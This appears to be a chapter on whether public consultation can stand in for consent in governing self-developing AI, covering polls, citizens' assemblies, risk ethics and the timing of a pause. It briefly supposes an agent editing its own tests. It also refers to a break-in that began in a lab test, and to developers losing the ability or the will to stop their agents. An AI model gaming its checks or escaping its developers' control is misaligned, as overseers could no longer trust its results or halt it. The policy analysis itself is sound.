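Staff can protest by resigning as well as by signing letters. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

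Employees' most dramatic use of their power was to overrule the board that supervised their company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Many of the employees held shares they would soon be able to sell at a high price, so their interests were not the same as the public's.

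Automation may also weaken researchers' bargaining position. Their threat to resign is serious when a company cannot run experiments without them, but it will be less so if agents can do most of the work. Staff who want a say over self-developing AI therefore have a reason to ask for it early.

#### Protection for people who speak up

An employee who sees a danger that managers are ignoring may have to report it outside the company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

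California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Few of the other arrangements described here require a company to reply.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that an agent had edited its own tests might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more widely, but mainly when they report something they believe is illegal, and letting AI double the speed of research is not illegal.

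### What opinion polls can establish

Polls can reach people whom companies might not think to consult. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing "too fast", 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

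CBS News and the polling company YouGov questioned 2,051 American adults between September 16 and 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News reports that very few wanted to stop AI altogether and that people preferred to slow it down. Yet most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These polls make it hard for a politician or an executive to claim that the public is demanding faster AI development. They are much weaker evidence of what people would give up to slow it down. Somebody who wants AI to slow down and America to stay ahead of China may want both countries to slow down, which would take an international agreement. Or the person may not have noticed the tension between the two wishes, because the questions came separately.

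"AI" also covers many things. A truck driver who told the Associated Press he was worried about self-driving trucks could think that AI was developing too fast without having heard that it does research. Pollsters could instead ask whether a company should have to pause if AI doubled the speed of the company's research. They could give half the sample the main argument for a pause and the other half the main argument against. If the two halves gave very different answers, opinion on the subject would not yet be settled.

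Arnstein had a similar complaint about surveys in poor neighbourhoods, where mothers kept saying they most wanted playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for. If they had known free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to learn about a subject. Its members hear from and question experts with different views, discuss the subject among themselves over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. The result shows what a cross-section of the public might think if it knew more. Huang and colleagues named discussion between participants as one of the main things their experiment lacked.

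In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its government convened 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. The panel could advise the government but not bind it, and its subject was far broader than self-developing AI.

The clearest examples of public bodies responding to a consultation come from outside AI research. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly could not change the constitution itself, but each body that received its work had to respond to it publicly.

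In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 proposals immediately, and the government weakened or dropped many more. Because he had made the promise in advance, the members could hold him to it. They met again in 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it low marks.

A citizens' assembly on self-developing AI would need several months, and a leading company might finish more than one new model in that time. The assembly would therefore be too slow to review a particular training run, but it could recommend what should trigger a pause and who should be able to order one. The companies or the government would have to agree beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date. Auditors would also have to give the members figures that most of the public never sees.

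## Whether consultation can stand in for consent

A citizens' assembly can advise a government or a company about a risk, but it doesn't let anyone refuse it. Medical research has a stricter rule. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made each subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A person invited to join a drug trial can say no for a bad reason or none, and the researchers have to accept this even if it delays a drug that would help many others.

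People can't opt out of the risks of self-developing AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still suffer if a company lost control of a model that was good at attacking hospitals or power grids.

### The argument from consent

An opponent of research on self-developing AI could argue as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a risk of serious harm for the sake of research unless each of them consents.
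2. Research on self-developing AI exposes everyone to a risk of serious harm.
3. Not everyone has consented, and researchers have no practical way of asking everyone.
4. Consultation is not consent.
5. Researchers therefore may not do this research, however widely they consult.

The argument is valid, but its demand for each person's consent is far too strict. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. If every resident could forbid this, the result would be "a society of stalemates" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Risk*, 2007). Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly objects that strict moral limits on risk "would rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary life. All research carries some risk too. A chemistry laboratory might burn down the building next door, but nobody asks the neighbours for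 their consent.

One possible fix is to ignore risks below a fixed size. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem with this in 1974. Most people think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is odd to say that a small enough chance of death violates no one's rights. Small risks also add up. If a million projects each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

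The right not to be put at risk must have exceptions, but that doesn't make every risky project an exception. For example, the fact that all driving carries some risk doesn't justify speeding past a school.

Whether the research endangers everyone depends on the project. The university team's coding agent could spread insecure code widely, but it seems unlikely to threaten the whole world. A threat on that scale is more plausible from a company whose most capable models help to build their successors, though experts disagree enormously about the size of the danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this disagreement with the one over the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. The two figures differed by a factor of 1,000, even though NASA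 had already flown the shuttle. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that people outside AI companies can therefore reasonably count the chance that the experts are wrong as part of the risk.

The claim that researchers can't ask everyone for consent is hard to dispute. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, adds that the information people would need may not exist, because nobody yet knows what a new technology will do. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. But requiring unanimity would let any member block the project, and requiring only a majority would let it proceed without the consent of those outvoted.

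Consultation differs from consent because the organisers can go ahead whatever people tell them. But people whom a developer consults early enough can change the design, whereas a patient asked for consent can usually only accept or refuse a treatment that somebody else designed.

So the argument fails because its first premise is too strong. But its critics still need to explain when some people may impose a risk on others who cannot refuse it.

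### One project, judged four ways

Suppose that a company's project has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, it will lead to medical treatments that give ten more years of life each to the tenth of the population who can afford them. If people have 40 years left on average, the risk reduces their life expectancy by 0.04 years, or about 15 days.

The simplest approach is to add up the expected gains and losses, which favors going ahead with the project because the average person gains about eleven and a half months. *Risk Ethics* points out that this reasoning makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else. It also leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. If every death counts equally, a one-in-1,000 chance of one death is worse than a one-in-100,000 chance of 50 deaths, and it is a mistake to prefer avoiding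 the second.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving may meet this test, because people on the road endanger each other but also get to travel. The company's project fails it, because nine-tenths of the population would lose 15 days each and get nothing in return. Making the treatments available to everyone would improve the company's case, but the test would still be harder to pass than it is for driving. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI company can impose a comparable risk on the people who run it.

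#### The strongest individual complaint

Contractualists hold that an action is right only if the people who perform it can justify it to each person it affects. They compare individual complaints without adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. What counts as a complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Johann Frick's answer with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick judges complaints by each child's prospects beforehand. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child and is the better choice, although about 1,000 children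 will die.

Frick's approach would allow the company's project, because a person who stands to gain ten years has a far stronger complaint against stopping it than a person who stands to lose 15 days has against going ahead. It would allow the project even if only one person in 1,000 gained the ten years, although the average person would then lose 11 days. A stricter contractualist rule could protect the majority by allowing a risk only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation.

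| Approach | A tenth gain ten years | One in 1,000 gains ten years | Everyone gains one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Go ahead | Stop | Go ahead |
| Hansson's fair system | Stop | Stop | Go ahead, if the wider system is fair |
| Frick's individual prospects | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| A vote, if people vote for their own interests | Stop | Stop | Go ahead |

The middle column assumes that people know in advance who will benefit. If they don't, everyone expects to lose 11 days, and the same project would be unacceptable under Frick's approach. Rüger objects to making the verdict depend on what people happen to know. In one of his examples, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or disfigure 25 others. If the hostages stand in clear glass boxes, Frick's approach favours saving the one who would die. If the boxes are opaque, it favours letting the villain kill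 someone, because that gives each hostage better prospects (9.62 out of 10, compared with 9.52). It seems wrong that someone should die because the boxes were painted. An AI company that judged its projects this way might also prefer not to find out who would lose from them.

Other contractualists look at the outcomes instead. They would reject the riskier vaccine because, among a million children with independent risks, some are practically certain to die. The AI risk supposed here has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. These contractualists therefore also need a rule for how much an unlikely outcome counts, which is most of what people disagree about in AI.

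*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also argues that Frick's approach cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice deserve compensation. Compensation is irrelevant if everyone dies, but it matters for smaller accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could set money aside for victims before a run starts.

#### Permission from a legitimate authority

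Democratic authorisation settles who makes a decision, but not what the decision should be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists now set the acceptable level of risk themselves, when that choice should follow democratic deliberation. This criticism is fair, because the choice depends on people's values as well as on how likely an accident is.

A vote can still be unjust. If 60% of people gained from the company's project and the rest only bore the risk, a selfish majority would approve it. A national parliament also has no authority from people abroad, who would die in the same disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to *Are we Doomed to an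 AI Race?* (2026). Asking for both is sensible, but public support in one country would not mean that people abroad had consented.

Hansson's test seems the best guide to what an authority should demand of a company, because it depends on what each person gets in return for the danger. Someone other than the company should certify that it has passed.

### An experiment on society

Van de Poel offers a more practical replacement for individual consent. A technology is experimental as long as people have little experience of operating it, so putting it into use is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Van de Poel derives 16 conditions for a responsible experiment from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice.

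Many of van de Poel's conditions are about learning without doing too much damage. Developers should try safer ways of gaining knowledge first, start small, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology. Other conditions protect the people involved, who should receive information, influence the experiment and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Its benefits and dangers should be distributed fairly, and developers should reverse any harm or, where they can't, compensate for it. A stronger moral reason can override any of these conditions, so van de Poel does not intend them as a checklist.

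A city testing self-driving cars could meet most of them by allowing ten cars on a few streets and adding more only after a safe year. They are much harder to meet with self-developing AI. Laboratory tests should come before exposure to society, but the Hugging Face break-in started in a laboratory test. Small steps are also difficult to define, because rewriting one line of an agent's code may greatly change its behaviour. The agent may then make several more changes before anyone has learned from the first.

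For consultation to stand in for consent, developers must be able to stop the experiment. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* notes that experimenters usually work under controlled conditions that let them do this. OpenAI can halt a job on its own computers within 35 seconds, but no developer can recall code that other people have copied. A company may also become unwilling to stop before it becomes unable to, because if its agents do most of its research, switching them off would mean giving up most of that research.

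The university team can restore last week's version of its agent, but it cannot undo a break-in at a website that criminals entered through one of the agent's patches. When the risk is global, people cannot withdraw at all. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, finds a milder form of this problem in tests on public streets and in shops, where researchers could not uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. Mollen concludes that such research needs its own ethical rules and independent oversight, which seems right for AI research too.

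Van de Poel prefers this gradual approach to elaborate predictions, partly because dramatic scenarios distract people from likelier problems. An example is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume everything on the planet. AI researchers could make the same mistake by thinking about extinction and ignoring insecure code. But people can learn from trial and error only if they survive the error, so they have to rely on predictions, however poor, for the few mistakes that nobody could survive or undo.

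### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the underlying problem in a 1980 book. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

A single ethics review faces this dilemma whenever it is held. Before the university agent's first run, a committee could change anything about the project but would have little evidence to go on. A year later it might have excellent evidence, but the project would be harder to change because hundreds of programs would contain the agent's patches and the students would have forgotten how to work without it. With self-developing AI, the dilemma can also arise within a few days, because one version may help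 to produce the next before evidence about it arrives.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct later. Genus and Stirling list several of his other remedies, including keeping options open and limiting the dogmatism of experts. For AI, this suggests that any decision that would make it impossible to go back should also trigger a new review. The team should need new approval before it deletes the last version that people understand, and a company should need it before dismissing the researchers who could carry on without AI. Keeping those researchers and maintaining an older system costs money, but without them a late warning may be of no use.

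### Deaths during a delay

Reviews take time, and people die while they wait for better medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this objection most fully. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than any human might find ways to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to heart surgery that might kill a patient who would die without it.

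In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. In more realistic versions, where safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the danger is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast progress on safety favours an early launch because a short wait is enough. Very slow progress can also favour one, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, Bostrom would develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use.

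Critics have replied that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. That is a good reason not to treat life expectancy as the whole of morality, and Bostrom does not claim that the analysis is complete. The surgery comparison has a more basic flaw, because heart patients choose for themselves, while here the surgeon would operate on everyone, including those who had refused. Haggstrom, who is 58 and might be expected to welcome faster medical progress, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65 and finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

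Delay can be worthwhile even if only the number of lives matters. Suppose a six-week pause postponed the end of all deaths by six weeks. About 7.1 million people would die in that time, or a little under 0.1% of the world's population. On average, the pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance that the technology would kill everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. A year's pause would need to reduce it by about three-quarters of a point. These figures overstate the deaths caused by delay, since no technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived.

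Waiting alone may not reduce the danger enough to justify a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while its existing systems remain dangerous. Another month is justified only if the safety research done in that month removes more future danger than people face while they wait. Anyone who demands a delay should therefore explain what will happen during it.

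### Vetoes and loud voices

A right to refuse can give control to the most stubborn person consulted. If each member of a 100-person panel has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly objecting to a worthwhile project, and one objection is enough to block it, the panel will block the project 63% of the time. Treating silence as agreement creates a different imbalance, because confident people object more readily than shy ones.

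This is a strong argument against individual vetoes but a weak one against giving the public any power to refuse. If it took 20 objections to block the project, mistakes of this kind would almost never stop it. A panel chosen by lot, with a secret ballot, would also give loud members less influence. People who face unusual danger could have a separate right to demand protection, but not to end the project for everyone.

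Leaving the decision where it is now would still give the loudest voices influence, since companies are among them. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's aim as giving people outside established interests more influence over technology. Consultation replaces none of what consent does if a company merely listens, but it can replace some if the research needs approval from a public body that can refuse it and must give its reasons to the people at risk.

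### Those who cannot be asked

People who are not yet born can't consent, vote or join a panel. Bostrom's calculation deliberately covers only people alive today. Counting everyone who might ever live can reverse the result. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity's survival more likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving extinction so much weight, and there is something uncomfortable about asking a dying patient to wait for the sake of people who may never exist.

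Contractualists have particular difficulty with human extinction, because a person who is never born has no complaint. But many possible disasters would leave survivors, whose grandchildren would have to live with whatever today's developers had made permanent. This is another reason to prefer decisions that later generations can undo.

The AI systems might also have interests. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that building artificial general intelligence would create responsibilities towards the systems, and that people who want to build it should have to show that its risks are manageable. Nobody knows whether any present system can be harmed in the morally relevant sense. If one could, a process that creates versions, tests them and discards most of them would need a justification beyond its usefulness to people. Asking the system for consent would settle very little, because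 its developers, or an earlier version of it, would have trained it to give the answer.
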